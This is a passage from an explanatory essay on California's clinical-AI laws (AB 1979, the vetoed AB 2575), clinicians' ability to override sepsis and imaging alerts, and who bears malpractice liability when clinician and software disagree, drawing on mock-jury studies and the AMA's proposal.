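The earliest wording could have banned most clinical decision support, since recognising sepsis requires professional judgement. The later change from exercising judgement to retaining the ability to exercise it matters most for override. The stricter wording would have required a hospital to ensure that somebody thought about each decision, but under the signed wording it could argue that a working override button is enough, even if nobody on the ward has time to use it. Courts may eventually interpret "reasonable steps" more strictly, but they have not yet had the chance.

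The changes won over some opponents. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of the July version lists five supporters and more than 30 opponents, including Epic, Kaiser Permanente and many chambers of commerce. The California Hospital Association's *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)* reports that the association, which had opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it, later became neutral.

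The bill's author, Assemblymember Mia Bonta, cited the University of Michigan study in which biased models made clinicians less accurate. The study is good evidence that biased software is dangerous, but it offers weaker support for this law, because the clinicians were free to reject the model's advice and many followed it anyway.

Enforcement is also thin. The state's medical boards can act against a doctor who breaks the law, and a licensing board can seek an injunction if the violation amounts to practising without a licence. Other agencies keep their existing powers. AB 1979 doesn't give a nurse a specific way to complain that her hospital pressures her to accept every flag. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes the measure under the heading "Empowering doctors to make the final call", which overstates what the text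 does.

The signed law may also leave out the simplest scores. The July version covered any automated decision system that produced a score to inform care, including those based on plain data analytics. The final version covers only "an artificial intelligence system", defined as one that infers from its input how to generate an output. An early warning score such as NEWS arguably does not infer anything, because it adds up points from a fixed table. A nurse might then have legal protection for her judgement about a machine-learning alert but not about a NEWS alert for the same patient.

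### The protection that Newsom vetoed

According to the text published by CalMatters (2026), AB 2575 would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker who provides direct patient care "based solely on" the worker's override of clinical decision support or reliance on it. Protecting both is important because a worker who fears blame only for following the software has a reason to reject good advice.

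The worker would still have had to meet the standard of care (the care a reasonably careful professional would give) and follow the hospital's ordinary written procedures, but not any procedure that required her to accept the software's output. For example, a hospital could have disciplined a nurse for failing to examine a flagged patient within 15 minutes, but not for breaking a rule that every flagged patient must get antibiotics. A rule that she must call a doctor after every flag would have been harder to classify, because it leaves the diagnosis open but makes her act on the software's output.

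The bill's other main provision would have limited the defences available in lawsuits. California already prevents a company from defending itself by claiming that its AI caused the harm autonomously, but the company can still blame the clinician. Suppose software labels a bleeding patient "low risk", the nurse doesn't change the label, and the patient dies. If the family sues the developer, the developer could argue that the nurse's failure to override was a "superseding cause", an intervening event that ends the developer's responsibility. AB 2575 would have ruled out this defence for anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the software. The developer could still have argued that the nurse shared the blame, or that it had clearly warned the hospital about the software's limits. If a court put 30% of the fault on the nurse and 70% on the developer, the developer could not have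 used the nurse's failure to avoid responsibility for its 70%.

An earlier version of the bill would also have given clinicians the right, from July 2027, to ask their hospital for an inventory of its clinical decision support systems and for each system's intended patients, training data, validation and performance. When interviewers asked users of TREWS and CONCERN about trust, they said they wanted this kind of evidence. Lawmakers removed the provision before the bill reached Newsom, so it was not part of what he vetoed.

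### The arguments over AB 2575

In a statement quoted by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), supporters argued that employers force health workers to use AI tools, and that workers shouldn't have to set aside their own judgement or be liable for the AI's errors when they use that judgement. National Nurses United, the country's largest nurses' union, urged Newsom to sign the bills, arguing that nurses catch errors every day before they reach patients.

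That last argument is sound but incomplete, because nurses also dismiss correct alerts, and their employers need to be able to respond. The California Hospital Association's *Urge Senators to Oppose Assembly Bill 2575* warned that under the bill, hospitals could not take corrective action if a clinician wrongly overrode an accurate safety alert and harmed a patient. After the veto, the association repeated on its bill tracker that a hospital could not have acted against the worker "even when a patient is harmed".

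This is hard to reconcile with the bill's final text, which protected a worker from punishment for the override alone and left her duty to meet the standard of care intact. If the surgeon dismissed a sepsis flag without looking at a patient who was obviously very ill, the hospital could have disciplined her for failing to examine him, but not merely for overriding the flag.

In some ways the protection was too weak. Because of the word "solely", it might not have applied if the employer had any other genuine reason, such as the late paperwork that most nurses on a busy ward have.

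The California Hospital Association also argued in *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026) that hospitals use AI only to assist the people who make care decisions. If so, a rule against punishing those people for deciding differently from the AI should burden hospitals little. In a letter about an earlier version of the bill, the association and its allies predicted "perverse liability incentives" and less access to useful technology. This concern is real, because a hospital that knows it can't pass all the blame to its staff may decide against software that would have saved more patients than it harmed.

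Newsom gave a narrower reason for his veto than any of these. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), an essay by Azra Bihorac, reports that he objected to having the Labor Commissioner, who enforces the state's employment laws, judge clinical standards outside the office's expertise. His veto message didn't discuss the provision on lawsuits, so his view of it is unknown.

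Lawmakers apparently anticipated this objection. Under the final text, the commissioner would have decided only whether the employer had retaliated, not whether the worker had met her clinical duties. But the two questions are hard to separate. If a hospital suspends a nurse after she dismisses a correct flag, and claims the reason was her poor examination, the commissioner has to consider whether that complaint is plausible to determine whether it was the real reason.

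The commissioner could investigate this without much medical knowledge by comparing the nurse with other staff. If the hospital usually responds to a poor examination with extra training, and suspended only the nurse who had contradicted the software, retaliation is a likely explanation. The difficulty Newsom raised is real, but the commissioner could probably have handled many cases alone, and perhaps the rest with clinical advice.

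Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded*, reports that union leaders had pressed Newsom to sign eight AI bills and linked the bills to their support for a possible presidential campaign. He signed only some of them.

### Control on paper and control on the ward

A clinician can have a legal right to disagree, an override button and an explanation of the score, and still follow the software because her working conditions leave her little choice. The first constraint is time. On the invented ward with 64 flags, a nurse who spends ten minutes examining each flagged patient and reading the record needs ten hours and 40 minutes of a 12-hour shift. If the hospital has staffed the ward for three minutes per flag, she can click an answer but can do little to check whether it is right.

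Requiring clinicians to explain each dismissal adds to their workload. Only 16 of those 64 flags are correct, so a clinician who judges perfectly will dismiss 48. If each dismissal needs a two-minute explanation and each confirmation needs a single click, she will spend 96 minutes typing explanations.

Targets for following flags can do more damage than forms. Suppose staff follow only a quarter of 64 flags, and managers set a target of half. If only 16 of the flags are correct, even a clinician who never makes a mistake must follow at least 16 that she knows are wrong to reach 32. Managers may see the result as better compliance. Such a target might not violate AB 1979, because each flag still has an override button.

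Accounts from nurses suggest that such pressures exist, though they don't show how common they are. Wells and Park (2026) open *AI Comes for Nursing* with a night shift worked by Susan, a fictional nurse whose day they describe as a composite of real nurses' experiences. All week she has failed to find anyone on the staff who can override the AI system that schedules her shifts. As she goes to check one patient, a remote "virtual nurse", whose name and location she never learns, sends her to another at risk of falling. Later she checks AI-written summaries and orders for errors. By morning she has dealt with at least eight kinds of AI.

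Wells and Park wrote the report for the AI Now Institute, a research group openly critical of the AI industry, and drew on focus groups with nurses. Focus groups are good for discovering problems that a hospital's software logs would miss, but they can't establish how many nurses have these problems, and people with complaints may be more willing to take part. Wells and Park also find that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without guidance on who is responsible for errors. They cite a magazine article and a survey by National Nurses United, a union that was campaigning on the issue.

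Still, two details of Susan's shift point to gaps in the new law. First, a scheduling system doesn't diagnose or treat anyone, so AB 1979 probably doesn't cover it, but it helps determine how long a nurse can spend on each flag. Second, a person relays the instruction to visit the patient at risk of falling. Susan could refuse and stay with her first patient, but if the second one fell, the record would show that she had ignored a warning and might not show whom she was caring for at the time.

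Clinicians have the least control when software acts before anyone has reviewed the score. Some hospitals let an alert summon the rapid response team automatically. A surgeon who disagrees must then send the team away, which is much harder than dismissing an on-screen message. AB 1979 probably allows this, because calling for help doesn't require a licence. If the software ordered antibiotics by itself, it would probably be performing a licensed function, and the hospital would be breaking the law. An automatic order for a repeat lactate test is harder to classify, since hospitals often let nurses order routine tests under a standing protocol.

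Requiring a professional to approve every automated result could use up the time that staff need for difficult cases. Newsom vetoed another bill, SB 903, which would have let AI score a mental health questionnaire but allowed only a licensed professional to interpret the result. According to Nonalgorithmic, he objected to the breadth of the restrictions, including the need for direct approval of routine screening decisions. A clinic that screens 500 people a week would need almost 17 hours to spend two minutes on each result, and reviewers working at that pace might soon approve everything.

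### The case against unrestricted override

Hospitals adopt scores partly to make care more consistent, and letting doctors override them without restriction would undo some of that. In the Texas study of chest pain, doctors' decisions to admit low-risk patients varied with the hospital and with the patient's race or ethnicity, even after adjustment. A right to disagree protects both the doctor who notices a rigid abdomen and the doctor who takes some patients' pain less seriously, and the audit record of a single case may look the same for both.

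This is a strong argument for reviewing overrides, but a much weaker one for punishing staff who make them. A hospital can detect this kind of bias only across many patients, so it needs complete and honest records. Staff who fear punishment will confirm flags they don't believe, or choose whichever override reason is least likely to attract attention.

Individual override records are also too small to identify bad doctors reliably. Among the alerts that clinicians dismissed in the TREWS study, 12.6% were for patients with sepsis. If a doctor dismisses 30 alerts and six of those patients turn out to have sepsis, her rate is 20%, considerably worse than average. But even if every doctor had exactly the average risk of error, about one in six would do at least that badly by chance. A hospital with 100 such doctors could therefore discipline about 17 of them for results due to chance.

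A hospital can limit the most dangerous overrides without restricting the rest. It could let any clinician dismiss a flag for possible sepsis in a stable patient, but ask a second clinician to examine the patient before anyone dismisses a flag for septic shock. The second clinician should do this without knowing what the first decided. If they disagree, the patient could get treatment while they settle it, because a few hours of unnecessary antibiotics usually do less harm than a few hours of untreated shock.

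## Who is blamed when clinician and software disagree

Suppose the surgical patient whose flag the surgeon dismissed at 15:25 later dies of sepsis. His family may sue for compensation, and a court would decide who is legally liable. Even without a lawsuit, the state medical board may investigate the surgeon and restrict or withdraw her licence as professional discipline. Relatives, colleagues and the public will also form views about who was at fault. This perceived blame matters legally in the United States, where juries of ordinary people decide malpractice trials.

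A death doesn't by itself make anyone liable, because patients in both the US and Germany generally have to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). The surgeon breached her duty only if a reasonably careful surgeon, knowing what she knew at 15:25, would not have dismissed the flag. If the patient became septic only that evening, the surgeon may have done nothing wrong.

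### The four possible cases

This table shows who is typically at risk of being successfully sued. Details vary with local law and the contract between the hospital and the developer.

| What happened | Clinician | Hospital | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the software, which was right | Low risk | Low risk | Low risk |
| Followed the software, which was wrong | At risk if a careful colleague would have noticed the error | At risk if it chose the software badly or made staff follow it | At risk if the product was defective, but may argue that the clinician had the final say |
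| Overrode the software, which was right | At most risk, because she had a warning and rejected it | At risk for its employees' mistakes, or if it gave them no time to check | Low risk, because the software gave the warning |
| Overrode the software, which was wrong | Low risk in court, but may have broken a hospital rule | Low risk | Low risk |

Courts rarely hear about clinicians who correctly override flags, because those patients usually come to no harm. If a doctor rightly dismissed 48 flags and wrongly dismissed one, for example, a jury would hear only about the mistake.

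Courts have decided very few cases on this question. One wrongful death case, involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities, reached Alabama's Supreme Court in 2023. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the developer wasn't liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The doctors' power to overrule the software therefore protected its developer. In the same article, Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, says US courts are increasingly holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do, so other judges may not follow Alabama.

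Richard Anderson, who runs the largest doctor-owned malpractice insurer in the US, has seen almost no AI-related lawsuits, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026). His experience is better evidence that such lawsuits are rare than the shortage of published rulings, because most malpractice claims settle privately and an insurer sees those too. But lawsuits over a new technology often take years to appear. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites data from Cook County, Illinois, where the first lawsuit over ultrasound came more than ten years after its introduction, compared with eight years for CT scans and four for MRI.

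### What mock jurors made of a missed brain bleed

Because there are so few real cases to study, researchers have used hypothetical ones. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published one such experiment, with 1,334 US adults, in *NEJM AI*, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. Participants read about lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One version didn't mention AI. In the other four, the AI either found the abnormality or also missed it, and participants either were or weren't told how often the AI made mistakes.

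Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives most of the results for the brain bleed:

| What participants read about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 56% |
| It missed the bleed too | 50% |
| It missed the bleed too, and a known share of its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| It found the bleed, but the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% |

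Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that 78.7% of participants sided with the plaintiff in the lung cancer case when the radiologist had rejected the AI's correct finding. Information about the AI's error rate made participants more lenient towards radiologists who had contradicted it.

Bernstein suggests that people expect AI to be perfect, and sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn that it makes mistakes. This explains the fall from 50% to 33% less well, because there the radiologist had agreed with the AI. Perhaps learning the error rate reminded participants that some bleeds are hard to find.

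These percentages don't measure the chances of losing a real trial, in which jurors hear rival experts and discuss the evidence before they vote. They also apply only once a patient has been harmed, which good software should make less common. Suppose a radiologist working alone misses ten bleeds and loses 56% of the resulting lawsuits, or 5.6 on average. With software that flags eight of the ten, she accepts five flags and wrongly overrides three, while two bleeds are missed by both her and the software. At the study's rates, she would lose about 3.2 lawsuits (3 × 0.729 + 2 × 0.5). Each wrong override is harder to defend, but she loses fewer lawsuits overall because she misses fewer bleeds. She would be worse off than without the software only if she accepted fewer than two of the eight correct flags.

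### Does it help to look twice?

In March 2026, Bernstein and colleagues published a second experiment in *Nature Health* that reused the brain-bleed case. In it, a 50-year-old patient has signs of a stroke, and the radiologist reports no bleeding although the AI has flagged the scan. The patient receives a clot-dissolving drug, which makes the bleeding worse and causes permanent brain damage.

AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports how participants judged different versions of a malpractice case. When the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing about the AI's flag, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did, close to the 56% for a radiologist who had no AI.

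The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so the difference must come from how careful the process looked. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI. That explanation is odd because the radiologist had just rejected the AI's finding. Participants may have valued the second reading, or the fact that the first reading was independent of the AI, but the experiment can't separate the two. It also doesn't show whether a double reading would help when the AI misses the bleed as well.

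### When the disagreement is about treatment

A doctor may harm the patient by either following or rejecting treatment advice, and rejecting it is not the same as overlooking something visible on a scan. Legal scholars had warned that doctors would take a legal risk by following AI advice that departs from standard care, and Anderson argues the same. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this with 2,000 US adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with new American participants, and added German doctors and members of the German public. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on the opinions of independent medical experts.

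Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor had consulted the hospital's AI system about her chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision:

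| Dose the doctor gave | Did the AI recommend it? | US public | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | No | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Yes | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | No | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Among Americans, the AI's agreement with the doctor added 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave, and giving the standard dose added 0.29 points whatever the AI recommended. The Americans seem to have treated the AI somewhat like a colleague's second opinion. Its agreement made a bigger difference to German doctors when the dose was nonstandard (0.76 points), and almost none to the German public (0.07).

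Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that doctors have a strong incentive to follow AI advice that matches standard care. "Strong" overstates the incentive, because even the lowest rating in the table is on the reasonable side of the scale's midpoint. The results also give little support to the warning that doctors would be punished for following unusual AI advice, since all three groups rated accepting such advice about the same as rejecting it.

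### From the CT scan to the ward

Hindsight counts against a surgeon who dismisses a correct sepsis flag, just as it does against a radiologist who rejects a correct finding. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that jurors find it hard to excuse an expert for missing an abnormality on a scan once someone has pointed it out. A flag marked "possible sepsis, 14:10" could have a similar effect on jurors who already know that the patient died of sepsis.

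Sepsis monitors raise far more false alerts than the single scan in the experiments suggests, and ward staff dismiss them throughout the day. In the validation study of Bayesian Health's device, about seven in eight alerts were false. The surgeon's lawyer would want jurors to hear this, since participants in Bernstein's study were more lenient when given error rates. The family's lawyer could answer that an alert is only a prompt to examine the patient, which is worth doing even if most alerts are false. Neither experiment tested how jurors would weigh these arguments.

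*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists about software that flags possible brain bleeds, sometimes falsely. Only 12 agreed that false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and only two trusted the software when it conflicted with their first impression. The mock jurors, who had no experience of the software's false alarms, seem to have taken an AI finding much more seriously.

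An expert witness can reread an archived CT scan years later but can't examine the surgical patient as he was at 15:25, so the court has to rely on measurements, notes and memories. If the surgeon wrote little down, the flag may be the clearest evidence in the file. A ward flag may also have reached a nurse, the surgeon and the night doctor, which makes it harder to decide who should have acted.

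### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The crumple zone at the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. A related term, "liability sink", describes a clinician who is held legally liable for a system's errors because she was the last person to approve its output.

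Johns Hopkins researchers made a similar argument in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025, writing that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people think operators control the technology. According to Bettelheim, they noted that people consistently saw doctors as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. This shows whom people blame, but whether the blame is undue depends on what the doctor could control.

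The surgeon didn't choose the threshold, the model's inputs or the number of patients on her list. If the software relied on another patient's laboratory result, and the screen gave her no way to see this, it would be unfair to blame her for following the software. But she could have gone back to examine her patient before she dismissed the flag. A nurse with three minutes for each of 64 flags had much less choice, and it would be fairer to blame the hospital that set her workload.

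The opposing view is that the person who makes the final decision, with the patient in front of her, should answer for it. Unlike the developer, she can see that the patient is confused or grey. Doctors also insist on keeping the final say, and they can't reasonably claim that authority while refusing responsibility for the results. If responsibility were spread across many people, each might assume that someone else had checked.

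Professional regulators in the US lean towards holding doctors responsible. State medical boards, which include many doctors, have largely controlled medical licences (Shachar, Baruch and King, *Encroachment on the Medical Profession*, 2026). Jesse Ehrenfeld of the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, told Law360 that principles issued by the boards' national federation make doctors "solely liable" for harm from these tools. The AMA wants shared liability. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, told Law360 that the emphasis on doctors surprised him and that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI poorly.

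Ehrenfeld's own test is to blame whoever was best placed to prevent the harm. This works better in the four cases than always blaming the same party. A developer is best placed to fix software that misreads laboratory units, a hospital can hire another nurse, and a surgeon can examine her patient. If several of them failed, a court can divide the blame. The vetoed California bill AB 2575 would have supported this by stopping developers from using a clinician's failure to override the software as a complete defence.

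### The audit record as evidence

Lawyers may ask whether the clinician considered the AI's output, whether and why she overrode it, and whether she documented her own reasoning, according to MDLinx's *AI and malpractice risk*. An audit record can answer the first two questions almost to the second, and may answer the third. Here is how it might look for two surgeons who dismissed the same flag:

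| | First surgeon | Second surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the flag | 14:22 | 14:22 |
| Opened the lactate report | 14:23 | Never |
| Dismissed the flag | 15:25, after a repeat test | 14:22, four seconds after opening it |
| Reason | "Pain and steroids explain pulse and white cells. Lactate falling after fluids." | "Other" |

The first record is a good defence even if the surgeon was wrong, because it shows what she knew and how she reasoned. The second makes the surgeon look careless, though he or she may have spent the previous ten minutes examining the patient and already known the lactate result, neither of which the software recorded. Speed is also weak evidence of carelessness, since the fastest dismissals in the TREWS study were the least likely to involve sepsis.

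Drill-down can expose clinicians to more blame. If the software shows only "possible sepsis", a surgeon can truthfully say that she had no way to check its reasons. If it also links to the laboratory report, the family's lawyer can ask why she didn't open it. A developer could also add links to hundreds of entries that nobody has time to read, and later argue that the crucial one was available.

The same records can also help clinicians by showing that someone else was at fault. They may show that a nurse received 64 flags in one shift, or that the software used an old lactate result without displaying its date. Clinicians therefore have reason to want complete logs, but only if these include workload and what appeared on the screen, because a log of only their clicks mostly helps other people blame them.

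The experiment with two readings suggests that a judgement made before the flag could be particularly valuable in court. If the surgeon had written at 13:50 that the patient's fast pulse was due to pain, jurors could see that she had assessed him independently. Doctors already write such notes on ward rounds, so this needn't add any work. The note would be less convincing if the patient had clearly got worse between 13:50 and the flag.

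### Treating the lawsuit instead of the patient

Doctors who fear blame may order a test or treatment mainly to protect themselves, which is called defensive medicine. Grayson Baird, who worked on both mock-jury studies, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists feel pressure to go along with the software because a mistaken disagreement "will be used against you". Patients then face extra scans, anxiety and discomfort, and everyone pays more for health care.

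The rule for treating sepsis shows how this works: treat when the chance of sepsis is above C ÷ (C + B), where C is the cost of unnecessary treatment and B the benefit of treating real sepsis. Now suppose a wrong dismissal also has a personal cost L for the doctor, because she fears a lawsuit. Her own limit becomes

C ÷ (C + B + L)

Suppose the benefit of treating a patient with sepsis is four times the harm of treating one without it. A clinician who considers only the patient's interests would treat when the chance of sepsis is above 20%. If she also fears being sued for leaving sepsis untreated, and gives that fear five times the weight of the harm from unnecessary treatment, her threshold falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 4 + 5), or 10%. She will then treat patients with a 15% chance of sepsis, even though she expects treatment to do them more harm than good on average.

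Some pressure to take flags seriously could be useful, since the doctors who tested CORA lost more right answers through under-reliance than through over-reliance. But fear of a lawsuit is a crude way to correct this, because doctors can't tell in advance which flags a jury will see, so it also pushes them to act on wrong ones.

### The American Medical Association's proposal

In autumn 2026, the AMA set out a framework that divides responsibility for patient harm from clinical AI among doctors, developers and health systems. It also targets the indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which determine who pays for legal losses (summarised in Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). In November, the association called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient.

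The AMA's policy would hold hospitals, insurers and vendors responsible for harmful errors when they require doctors to use a particular product. It would also require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally support making developers and vendors responsible for monitoring their systems. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

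The American Medical Association has a good argument for protecting doctors from blame when hospitals require them to use software. If a required tool gives plausible advice based on incomplete laboratory results, and the doctor can't check its inputs, she has little chance to prevent the error. Better drill-down would weaken her claim to protection, because she could then have checked the inputs herself. Insurance for software companies would help patients too, since a judgment against a small company is worth little if the company can't pay.

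The proposal mainly helps doctors who follow software that turns out to be wrong. It does much less for the radiologist in Bernstein's experiments or the surgeon who dismissed a correct sepsis flag, because in those cases the AI product didn't cause the injury. A law that protected doctors only when they followed the software would give them another reason to accept flags they doubt. To avoid this, lawmakers could protect any doctor who examined the patient and recorded a reasonable basis for her decision, whether or not she agreed with the software.
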